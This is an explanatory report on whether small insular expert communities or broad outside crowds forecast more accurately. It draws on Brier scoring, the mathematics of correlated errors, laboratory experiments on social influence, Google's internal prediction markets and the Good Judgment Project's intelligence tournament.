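# Forecasting accuracy of small insular expert communities compared with broad outside crowds

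## What is being compared, and how accuracy is measured

Judgmental forecasting means predicting events by asking people what they expect, instead of relying on a statistical model alone. This report compares two kinds of group to see whose forecasts come closer to what happens, and by how much. An insular community has dense internal ties, selective entry, shared sources and few outside contacts. An outside crowd is made up of forecasters who do not belong to that community and have few ties to one another. Researchers have studied groups of roughly these two kinds in intelligence analysis, biomedicine, social science, energy and artificial intelligence (AI).

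Neither group is obviously more accurate. People inside a field usually know more, because they see results before publication and know about delays that haven't been announced. But they also read the same drafts and hear the same rumours, so when one of them is wrong, the others may well be wrong in the same direction. Outsiders make bigger mistakes individually, but some of those mistakes cancel when their forecasts are combined.

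Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasts of human-level AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND. They warn that AI laboratories and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated. They also point out that AI researchers are domain experts, with professional knowledge of the subject but no special skill at forecasting. Superforecasters, generalists named for their top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, have that skill but lack the domain knowledge. The researchers find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

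### Four properties that people confuse

The terms "experts" and "crowds" conflate four properties of a group: its size, its members' expertise, how closely they are connected, and how similar their opinions are. Each can vary independently of the others. For example, the world's cardiologists are numerous and expert, but most have never met. An office betting pool on an election is small and close-knit, but may include nobody who knows much about elections.

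How much forecasters agree is an especially poor guide to how closely they are connected. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability). Strangers, meanwhile, sometimes agree because they read the same newspaper.

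The most famous data set on crowd wisdom comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, reported that the median guess on 787 legible cards was 1,207 lb, against a true weight of 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found small copying errors. The corrected median was 1,208 lb, and the mean guess was 1,197 lb, exactly the ox's corrected weight.

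Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that the great majority of entrants in weight-judging contests like Galton's were probably butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle. He added that many of them competed often and compared notes afterwards. In his reply, Galton argued that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts, but he admitted that he had no facts with which to test this, and he suggested that future entry cards ask for an occupation. So the standard example of a wise crowd is a group whose size is known, but whose expertise and ties to one another are not.

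"Outsider" is also a relative term. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers of a geopolitical forecasting tournament named the top 2 percent of each year's participants superforecasters and gave them the chance to work together the following year. Superforecasters are therefore outsiders to virology or AI research but form a small, selected and partly connected group of their own.

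### Scoring a probability

Many forecasts are probabilities, and the usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. *A Brief on Brier Scores*, from the University of Virginia Library, describes the modern version for yes-or-no questions, in which scores run from 0 to 1 and lower is better.

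Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance to an event that happens, 30 percent to one that does not, and 90 percent to another that does not. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, and their mean is 0.31. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who said 50 percent all three times would have done better, with 0.25. The first two forecasts were more accurate than 50 percent, but the large error on the third outweighed them.

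Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score for weather forecasts because he wanted a measure that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that the chance of rain is 70 percent. Forecasting 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.21, the best possible in this case, since lower is better. Forecasting 100 percent gives 0.30, and forecasting 50 percent gives 0.25.

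Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, is only part of accuracy. In an example that Brier worked through, rain fell on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30 percent every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on his original scale, which runs to 2 instead of 1. The actual forecasts scored better, at 0.19, because they separated the wet occasions from the dry ones. A longer series of 85 forecasts also distinguished wetter occasions from drier ones but was poorly calibrated. Rain fell only half the time when the stated chance was 80 percent or more, and 7 percent of the time when it was below 20 percent.

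Brier scores also depend a good deal on luck. If an event truly has a 70 percent chance, even a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and a group that says 60 percent expects 0.22. Individual outcomes add so much noise that this gap of 0.01 reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions. In the tournament data that Satopää and colleagues analysed, participants in each group answered between 87 and 191 questions. Larger differences can be detected with fewer questions, but a narrow win on a dozen questions is very weak evidence that one group forecasts better than another.

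### What averaging can remove

An aggregate is one forecast made from many, such as their mean or median. The mathematics of pooling judgments goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group that decides by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. If members err independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, the chance of a correct majority rises toward certainty as the group grows. For example, if each member is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. If each member is right less than half the time, a correct majority becomes less likely as the group grows.

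The jury theorem's independence assumption is the one that fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another's votes, but the votes remain correlated if the voters share evidence, concepts or methods. Holding everything shared fixed would leave only independent errors, but in some of the situations held fixed the shared evidence misleads. Most voters are then wrong, and adding voters who rely on the same evidence does not correct it. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that the members of many expert panels all judge from one body of evidence.

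The Santa Fe Institute describes a model in which moderately sized expert panels are more accurate than large ones when they vote on mostly easy questions with some hard ones mixed in. On a hard question, where most experts are wrong, a large panel almost always makes the common mistake, while a smaller one is sometimes right by chance.

None of these correlations requires people to know one another, so they can also arise in outside crowds. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a newer way this can happen, in which many forecasters who never meet may share a source because they privately consult the same AI system.

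According to the diversity prediction theorem, which *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) discusses, the squared error of a group's mean numerical estimate always equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. The mean's squared error therefore can't exceed the members' average. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 90 and 120. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250, and the variance of their guesses is 225. The mean guess is 105, so its squared error is 25, which equals 250 minus 225.

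*Wisdom of crowds* found that the average forecast had larger errors when forecasters disagreed more in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running collection of economic forecasts that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes. This is consistent with the theorem, because hard questions plausibly increase both disagreement and individual error, and the increase in individual error can outweigh the benefit of disagreement. The amount of disagreement in a group is therefore not enough to establish whether its average forecast is accurate.

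Some disagreement among forecasters reflects information rather than error. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin tossed twice, where forecasters must give the probability of two heads. Someone who has seen neither toss says 25 percent. Someone who has seen the first toss says 0 or 50 percent, depending on how it fell. These answers vary because the forecaster has learned something relevant. If the forecaster has unknowingly watched an unrelated coin instead, the answers vary just as much, but the variation is all noise. A forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time will forecast too high on average, which is bias.

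Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that the simple mean improved tournament forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, including prediction markets, also reduced bias and extracted more information. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability.

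### The error of a group's average

A short formula puts these pieces together. Write each member's forecast as the truth, plus a bias b that the whole group shares, plus a personal error that averages zero over many questions and has a typical size of σ. Let ρ be the error correlation, the degree to which members err in the same direction on the same question, and let N be the number of members. The expected squared error of the group's average is then

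b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Averaging does not change b, because every member shares it. The variance of the averaged personal errors is the sum of N terms of size σ² and N(N − 1) cross terms of size ρσ², divided by N², which simplifies to the second part. The same result follows from a more general condition in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) if every member has equal weight, error and correlation.

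Any comparison between two groups' averages depends on individual skill, error correlation, and shared bias. Individual skill is how far off a typical member is. Error correlation (ρ) is how often members miss on the same side of the same question. Shared bias is a lean in one direction that persists from question to question. Group size (N) matters only through the term (1 − ρ)/N, which soon becomes tiny as N grows.

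As a made-up example, suppose two groups forecast how many weeks various building projects will take. Each of the 20 insiders is typically off by 10 weeks, and each of the 500 outsiders by 20. The typical error in the table is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Group | N | σ | ρ | b | Typical error of the average (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 20 | 10 | 0.6 | 0 | 7.9 |
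| Outsiders | 500 | 20 | 0.1 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Insiders with less correlated errors | 20 | 10 | 0.3 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Insiders without limit of number | ∞ | 10 | 0.6 | 0 | 7.7 |
| Insiders with a shared bias | 20 | 10 | 0.6 | 5 | 9.3 |
| Outsiders with a shared bias | 500 | 20 | 0.1 | 5 | 8.1 |

Each insider is twice as accurate as each outsider, but the outsiders' average has a lower error than the insiders' average, 6.4 against 7.9. If the correlation between insiders' errors drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the error of their average falls to 5.8, which is lower than the outsiders'. The two groups are equally accurate when that correlation is about 0.38. Nobody would notice such a difference in correlation by looking at the two groups' credentials.

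Recruiting more insiders barely helps, because at a correlation of 0.6 their error never drops below 7.7 weeks. Clemen and Winkler (1985) make the general point in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Here the twenty insiders are worth about 1.6 independent insiders. The five hundred outsiders are worth about ten independent outsiders, and seventeen of them would be enough to match the twenty insiders, so little of the crowd's advantage comes from its size.

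How much skill matters relative to low correlation depends on how many people one can ask. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* derives the best mix of forecasters when their errors are more correlated within types than across them. The most accurate type should be the majority in a small group, while the type whose members are least correlated with one another should dominate a large one. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* reaches a compatible result for large groups, where accuracy and diversity trade off linearly.

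Where past records exist, there is also an option between the small expert community and the broad crowd. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes research on the "select crowd", in which researchers rank the available judges on past performance and average only the best judges' estimates. A select crowd is small and skilled, but its members need not know one another.

Shared bias can undo either group's advantage. If the outsiders in the example shared a bias of 5 weeks too low and the insiders had no bias, the outsiders' error would be 8.1, slightly larger than the insiders' 7.9. Large crowds do have shared biases. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) cites three estimation experiments in which the crowd's mean missed the length of a paper strip by 1.8 percent, the number of candies in a jar by 16.5 percent and the number of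 pages in a book by 28.4 percent. In the tournament data, Satopää and colleagues found that untrained people who worked alone systematically overestimated the chance that the status quo would change. Their estimated bias was 0.46 (95 percent interval 0.29 to 0.65), on a scale where zero means no bias.

Bias and correlated error both make a group's members wrong in the same direction, and no one can tell the two apart on a single question. Over many questions, a biased group's forecasts are consistently too high or consistently too low, so a reader who knows its record can correct for the bias. Correlated errors make the forecasts too high on some questions and too low on others, which leaves no consistent error to correct.

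The 787 guesses of the Plymouth ox's weight had a standard deviation of about 62 lb. If they had no shared bias, the formula implies that their mean would typically miss by about 2 lb with independent errors and by about 14 lb with an error correlation of only 0.05. The mean actually missed by zero, which fits low correlation better, but this is a single result.

Whether a crowd counts as wise also depends on what it is compared with. Davis-Stober and colleagues call a crowd wise if its average has a lower expected error than one of its own members picked at random, and they find that this nearly always holds, even for biased crowds. They reanalysed data on sports predictions in which the information given to participants had increased their bias. The crowd's predictions were not particularly accurate, but they still beat those of its individual members. Beating another group is a much harder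 test, and evidence that a crowd outperforms its average member does not show whether it would outperform a separate, well-informed community.

Close ties also do not determine the error correlation ρ. Discussion can make members' errors more correlated, but a tight community that rewards dissent might have a lower ρ than a scattered public that relies on one news source. To isolate the effect of insularity, a study would have to compare groups of equal size and equal individual skill that differ only in their ties. Such groups are hard to find outside the laboratory, since the people who know one another best have often come together because they know the subject.

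## Experiments on what discussion does to a group's accuracy

In a laboratory, researchers can create ties among strangers by randomly assigning some people to learn what others think and the rest to work alone. Both groups have the same knowledge on average beforehand, so any systematic difference in accuracy comes from the contact. This separates the effect of ties from that of expertise more cleanly than field studies can, though the ties last minutes rather than years.

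### Seeing other people's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and seated them in separate cubicles. The students answered six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the authorities had registered there in 2006, and gave five successive answers to each. For two of the questions, they learned nothing about the others' answers between rounds. For another two they saw the mean of the group's latest answers, and for the last two they saw each person's answers. The questions assigned to each condition changed from session to session. Students earned money for answers close to the truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

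The guesses were badly skewed. The true number of murders was 198, but a few enormous guesses raised the mean of the first answers to 838. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so gives extreme values less weight. For the murders, it was 174.

When students could see other answers, the spread of the group's answers shrank sharply, but the error of its geometric mean hardly changed. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues scored each group from 0 to 6, where 6 means that the truth lies in the middle of the 12 answers and 0 means that it lies outside all of them. Seeing other answers lowered this score by about one point and left students more confident in their final answers than students in the control condition. Anyone who took agreement and confidence as signs of accuracy would have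 trusted these groups more after the exchange, even though their accuracy had hardly changed.

The group average did not become less accurate, however. The diversity prediction theorem implies that if a group's error stays the same while the variance of its answers falls, its members' average squared error also falls. Lorenz and colleagues also say that the mild contact they tested left out leaders, persuasion and group pressure, and that the harmful effects were weaker on easier questions.

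### Whom the group follows

How contact changes a group's average depends on who changes their answer and by how much. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, people repeatedly replace their answer with a weighted average of their own answer and the answers they can see. Under mild conditions, their answers converge on a weighted average of the starting answers. If everyone has equal influence, this is the plain mean. People have more influence if many others see their answers or if they refuse to change their own.

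Suppose the truth is 100 and five people guess 80, 90, 100, 130 and 150. Their mean is 110, with a squared error of 100, and the average squared error of the five guesses is 780. The table assumes that discussion continues until everyone agrees. One person may have extra weight, and all five share the remaining weight equally.

| Extra weight | Answer everyone ends with | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
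| None | 110 | 100 |
| 25 percent to the person who guessed 150 | 120 | 400 |
| 50 percent to the person who guessed 150 | 130 | 900 |
| 25 percent to the person who guessed 80 | 102.5 | 6 |

When members have equal influence, the group's answer doesn't change, but the members' average error falls from 780 to 100. If the highest guesser has an extra weight of one quarter, the group's answer gets worse, but the members' average error still falls. If the extra weight is one half, the group's answer gets worse and the members' average error rises. The guess of 80 was further from the truth than the group's mean, but it still helps because it errs in the opposite direction.

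Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested these predictions by randomly assigning people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group with no contact. Becker's 2018 dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail. Everyone in a decentralised network had the same number of contacts, while one randomly chosen person in each centralised network had far more than anyone else. The 1,360 participants took part online in groups of 40. They estimated quantities from pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Each person answered three times, and those in networks saw the average answer of their contacts between rounds.

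In the decentralised networks, the standard deviation of answers fell by 43 percent, the average individual error by 23 percent, and the error of the group's mean by 10 percent. In the control group, individual error fell by only 3 percent and the accuracy of the mean did not change significantly, so having a second and third try can't explain the improvement. Becker attributes the improvement to stubbornness among the better informed. People whose first answers were further off made larger revisions (a correlation of 0.41, or 0.25 after allowing for how far their answers were from their contacts' answers), which left the more accurate people with more influence.

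In the centralised networks, the group's mean moved toward the central person's first answer. The gap between that answer and the group's mean correlated at 0.92 with the change in the mean. When the central person pulled the mean toward the truth, its error fell by 43 percent, and when they pulled it away, its error rose by 19 percent. Across all trials, there was no reliable change in accuracy. Since the researchers chose the central person at random, the experiment cannot show what happens in a community that listens most to its best forecaster.

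Becker argues that Lorenz and colleagues found no gain in the group average because their experiment was too small. In simulations based on their published data, a study of that design would have missed a real improvement more than half the time. Becker also cites a 2011 reanalysis which confirmed that the students in Zurich had become more accurate individually. In both experiments, then, contact shrank the spread and helped the typical member. The results differ on whether the group's average improves. The larger study deserves more weight on that question, although a 10 percent gain is modest.

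Equal influence is not always best, either. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including both of these. Groups had a lower error with contact than without it when first guesses were heavily skewed, and a higher error when they were not. The researchers argue that a few wild guesses can pull a plain mean far off, while a randomly chosen influential person is unlikely to be one of the wild guessers. A median also limits the damage from wild guesses and needs no discussion, so part of the advantage of contact may come from using the mean as the average. The analysis also assumes that any contact makes influence less equal, even in networks where everyone has the same number of contacts.

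That assumption is more plausible for conversation than it sounds. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, treat informal discussion as a kind of centralised network because some people talk more or persuade better than others. One person can therefore have the most influence in a seminar even if everyone is allowed to speak.

### Several small groups instead of one crowd

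The most striking result in favour of discussion comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017). At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 audience members answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. Audience members then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Afterwards everyone answered all eight again alone.

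The main analysis uses the 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete answers. The average of four groups' consensus answers had an error 49.2 percent lower than the average of all 1,400 first answers. One group's consensus was no more accurate than the average of five separate first answers, so the gain appeared only when the researchers combined several groups that had not talked to one another.

Averaging the answers of 1,400 people removes almost all random error, so the error that remains is mostly shared bias. The 20 people could therefore beat that crowd only by being less biased. Navajas and colleagues found that the consensus answers were less biased than the plain average of the same members' first answers. The consensus answers also beat all seven simple rules the researchers tried for combining the first answers, including the median and a weighting by confidence. On questions that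 the groups had not discussed, answering a second time reduced the crowd's error by less than 3 percent.

Discussion also made answers more alike within each group but moved the groups' averages further apart, so it helped to draw on many groups. With the number of people held equal, revised answers from people in different groups had an average error 26 percent lower than revised answers from people in the same group. Five people from five different groups were enough to beat the average of all the first answers in the auditorium.

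Navajas and colleagues repeated the procedure in a laboratory with 100 students in 20 groups. The average of four groups again beat the first answers of the whole auditorium. When asked how they had reached agreement, the students rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" highest, at 7.7 out of 10. But the laboratory groups discussed the same four questions as the audience, so the replication confirms the result with new people but doesn't test it on new questions.

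These findings fit with those from Zurich and from the online networks. In all three experiments, contact made the answers of people in the same group more alike. The group's average improves when the people who know more also have more influence, as they did in the decentralised networks. Someone outside can benefit from combining many answers when the groups stay separate, because errors shared within one group can still cancel against the errors of others. An insular community resembles one of the tables in Buenos Aires, while several communities that don't read each other's work would resemble the whole auditorium.

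Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, show mathematically that a group's average improves when accurate members have more influence than members with typical opinions, up to the point where the group overshoots the truth. They also reanalysed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers. The spread of answers fell in 90 percent of the trials. In decentralised exchanges of numbers and in open discussion, people who changed their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when their group's average got worse. The most accurate people were as likely to benefit as others. Pilgrim and Becker could not measure each person's influence from these data, so their explanation of why some groups improve remains theoretical.

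Joining a well-connected community may therefore make someone a better forecaster, but a reader who would have averaged the members' separate opinions anyway gains little accuracy from their discussion and may lose some.

Influence does not always go to the people who are right. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory experiments on questions that have a provably correct answer but suggest a compelling wrong one. Groups whose members were in contact could easily settle on the wrong answer. People who first answered that they were not sure learned more than those who were confidently wrong. On such questions, the members who resist changing their answers may be the mistaken ones, and the mechanism that helped the decentralised networks would then make groups less accurate.

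### Groupthink and information cascades

Groupthink is one well-known explanation of how a close group can go wrong even when its members hold the information they need. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term for decisions in which the wish for cohesion keeps people from raising doubts. His 1972 case studies included the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. As Becker points out, such cases show that conformity can ruin a decision, but not that contact usually does. Janis picked disasters, so his cases don't show how often close groups decide well.

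An information cascade can form without social pressure. Suppose an urn holds either two red balls for every blue one or the reverse, and people take turns guessing which it is. Each person draws one ball in private, puts it back and announces a guess that everyone hears. The first two people go by their own draws. If both say red, a third person who has drawn blue should still say red, since two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so later draws don't affect the guesses. The first two people are both wrong one time in nine. If they disagree, their clues cancel and the next two start over. Overall, the group settles on the wrong answer one time in five, however many people join. If 101 people guessed separately and then took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand.

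Cascades depend on people acting one after another and seeing others' conclusions without the evidence behind them. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt (2020) conclude that social influence makes crowds less accurate when people decide in sequence. In the Zurich, online and Buenos Aires experiments, everyone first answered alone, which rules out a pure cascade. The Buenos Aires groups could also exchange reasons.

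Neither explanation accounts for the shrinking spread in Zurich, where students were anonymous and had no reason to please anyone. They probably changed their answers because other people's answers carry information. Psychologists call this informational influence and distinguish it from normative influence, the wish to fit in. Becker cites a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which both kinds of influence produced conformity, but anonymous participants conformed much less than those who could see one another. Anonymous experiments may therefore understate how much colleagues conform to each other's views.

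### Neighbours in Google's prediction markets

Google provides evidence from a real organisation whose staff share a hiring process. According to *Prediction Markets at Google* (Battelle, 2008), 1,463 employees bet play money over two and a half years on questions such as whether the company would open an office in Russia and how many users Gmail would have at the end of the quarter.

Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found strong correlations in the trading of people who sat within a few feet of one another. Google (2008) reported on its blog that the trades of people at nearby desks were the best predictor of a person's trades that the researchers had found. The researchers also used records of office moves and found that the correlation began shortly after people became neighbours. This points to contact as the cause, rather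 than similar people sitting together, although a move can also bring a new project and new information that the whole team shares.

The Google study shows that sitting close together makes people's forecasts more alike, but not whether it makes them less accurate. Neighbours who share accurate news about a product launch, for example, will make the same trades and be right.

Cowgill and colleagues found that the markets shared a bias toward optimism about Google, especially on days when its share price was rising. Insularity may not explain this bias, because newly hired employees were among the optimists, and they had presumably had the least time to form ties. No outsiders traded in these markets, so the results don't show whether a crowd with no stake in Google would have done better. Cowgill and colleagues also report that participation and success were both skewed toward engineers and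 other quantitatively minded staff, so the traders did not represent the whole company.

### From quick estimates to professional forecasts

The main objection to the laboratory evidence is that estimating a quantity in a minute is very different from forecasting over years inside a profession. Someone in the group may know the height of the Eiffel Tower, but nobody knows which drug will reach the market in ten years. Delaware Public Media raised a version of this objection about the Buenos Aires result, which rests on two studies of trivia and general knowledge.

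One experiment in Becker's dissertation used real forecasts. 1,286 people with at least a year of investing experience predicted the closing prices of 55 stocks and similar securities about four weeks ahead. For each security, 40 people saw the average forecast of four contacts between rounds, and another 40 worked alone. Seeing the contacts' average cut the spread of forecasts by more than half and the average individual error by 25 percent. The error of the group's mean fell from about 3.3 percent of the price to 3.0 percent, which was not a significant change. Accuracy also did not change significantly among the quarter of participants whose first forecasts were best. Seeing others' forecasts therefore helped individual investors but made almost no difference for someone who would have averaged the group's forecasts anyway.

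Four weeks is still short, and these investors were strangers. Like the experiments in Zurich and Buenos Aires and on the online networks, this one began with a round of independent answers, which is rare in a profession. Members of a profession have usually trained on the same textbooks and read the same drafts before anyone asks them for a forecast, so much of the convergence measured in the experiments has already happened. They also choose whom to admit and whom to listen to, whereas the researchers assigned contacts at random. Experiments on strangers isolate the effect of exchange but leave out selective entry, reputation and years of shared sources.

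The gains in the online networks also depended on accurate people changing their answers less, which requires some sense of one's own accuracy. Becker cautions that this link between accuracy and resistance to change, found on simple trivia questions, may not hold for beliefs in general. Forecasters learn how accurate they are by seeing their forecasts resolve, as the Good Judgment Project's teams did when they predicted world events in a US government tournament. In a field whose forecasts take a decade to resolve, members have little besides each other's confidence to judge accuracy by, and in the Zurich experiment, contact between participants raised their confidence without a matching gain in the group's accuracy.

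## US intelligence analysts and the public forecasting tournament

Between 1987 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts about politics and economics from people who studied those subjects for a living. Many of these experts were less accurate than chance (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*), and none beat simple rules such as extending the recent trend. Tetlock also found that experts did no better on questions in their own field than experts from other fields did.

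The experts' style of thinking mattered more. The experts Tetlock called foxes, who pieced together many small bits of knowledge and doubted grand theories, forecast better than those he called hedgehogs, who trusted one big idea and applied it to everything. He measured how individuals think, so the result doesn't show how close ties among experts affect accuracy, although a field that admits only believers in one theory would presumably end up with many hedgehogs.

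Tetlock and Mellers (2014) describe limits to these findings in *Judging political judgment*. The experts did worst when they forecast far ahead, often five years or more, and when they held strong theories and were not accountable for their forecasts. Intelligence analysts often forecast only months ahead and must defend their forecasts to their managers, so Tetlock's study does not show how accurate they are.

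### The tournament

By 2010, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, had set up classified prediction markets for employees with access to top-secret information, according to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*. In 2011 it added a public tournament in which five university-based teams recruited volunteers and competed to submit the most accurate probabilities. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that IARPA stopped funding the other teams after the second year. By 2015 the tournament had attracted more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million forecasts, according to Schoemaker and Tetlock's *Superforecasting* (2016).

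*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The volunteers gave probabilities on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office in Italy before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers as often as they liked until the question closed.

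The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. All had at least a bachelor's degree, 83 percent were men, and each had completed about two hours of psychological and political tests to join. They were outsiders to the intelligence agencies but far from a random sample of the public. The project paid them $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy, and published the best scores on leader boards.

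The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see how other people's forecasts were distributed, or to join online teams of up to 25 people who shared news and criticised one another's reasoning. Some people in each group also took a 45-minute course. The more effective version of the course taught them to check how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

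The first superforecasters were the 60 best forecasters of the first year, five from each experimental condition. The researchers put them into five teams of twelve.

### What training, teamwork and selection added

The table shows average Brier scores in the second year for questions open for at least a month. The scores are on Brier's original scale, so halving them converts them to the modern one.

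| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training cut the error by 8 percent for people working alone and about 12 percent for people in teams. Teamwork cut it by roughly a fifth. The superforecasters' error was about a third lower than that of trained people in ordinary teams. Superforecasters were already about as accurate in the first week of a question as people working alone were in the last week.

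Discussion improved accuracy more than seeing other people's forecasts did. In the first year, untrained people who worked alone scored 0.40 in the middle two weeks, those who saw the distribution of forecasts scored 0.39, and those in teams scored 0.33 (lower is better). Team members who wrote more comments tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was weak, at about 0.2.

Random assignment shows that training and teamwork caused these gains. The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain because they had better records, worked with others who had good records, and tried much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. All 60 went into elite teams, so there was no comparison group of equally good forecasters who kept working alone. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone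 and colleagues, 2015) describes superforecasters as partly discovered and partly created, which seems right but doesn't show how much each contributed to their lead.

Luck can't explain much of the first-year winners' success, because their scores didn't fall back toward the average in the second year. Kokotajlo reports that about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Across all forecasters, *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) links accuracy to cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork.

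The scores in the table are for the average member of each group, and the laboratory experiments showed that contact between members improves their individual accuracy more than the accuracy of their average answer. The tournament results fit that pattern. Kokotajlo quotes the project's researchers as finding that team members did 23 percent better than individuals, but teams did only about 10 percent better than "the wisdom of the crowd". Prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20 percent, and superforecaster teams beat the markets by 15 to 30 percent.

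Twelve people who talk all the time can therefore forecast better than hundreds who don't, which counts against a simple preference for large crowds. But apart from being small and close-knit, these teams had little in common with a profession. They admitted people on their forecasting records alone, and members saw their scores within months. According to Mellers, in Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis research finds*, members could discuss their reasons but still submit forecasts anonymously, which protected dissent. An academic field usually has none of these protections, so the elite teams show how well close-knit groups can forecast under good conditions.

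Trained teams could still be badly wrong together. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at roughly 20 percent, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31. One surprise is weak evidence that 20 percent was a bad forecast, but people who reason from the same base rate will all miss the same exceptions.

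### The 30 percent claim

In his Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* of 1 November 2013, David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had performed about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. In 2014 the project's leaders, Tetlock and Mellers, cited the column as a report that the tournament's best methods had beaten the intelligence community, although Ignatius's source was an unnamed participant in their own project.

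The famous claim that "superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent" usually rests on a 2015 study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues. The study compared the project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market on a classified network that is open only to government analysts. It used 139 questions from the third year of the tournament, between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The project's most accurate method scored 0.15 and the analysts' market 0.23, so that method's error was about 35 percent lower.

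That study can't have been the source of the column. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, point out that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published it. They don't know what he relied on, but suggest he may have seen results from the second year.

Goldstein and colleagues also did not test superforecasters separately. The method they compared with the market drew on a mix of forecasters, of whom only a small minority were superforecasters. A 2017 article by Mellers and colleagues nevertheless cited the study as evidence that superforecasters had outperformed analysts by roughly 30 percent. Leech and Yagudin (2022) repeated this claim in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the consultancy Arb Research. They corrected the review after a reader who had checked the data objected, and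 Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters.

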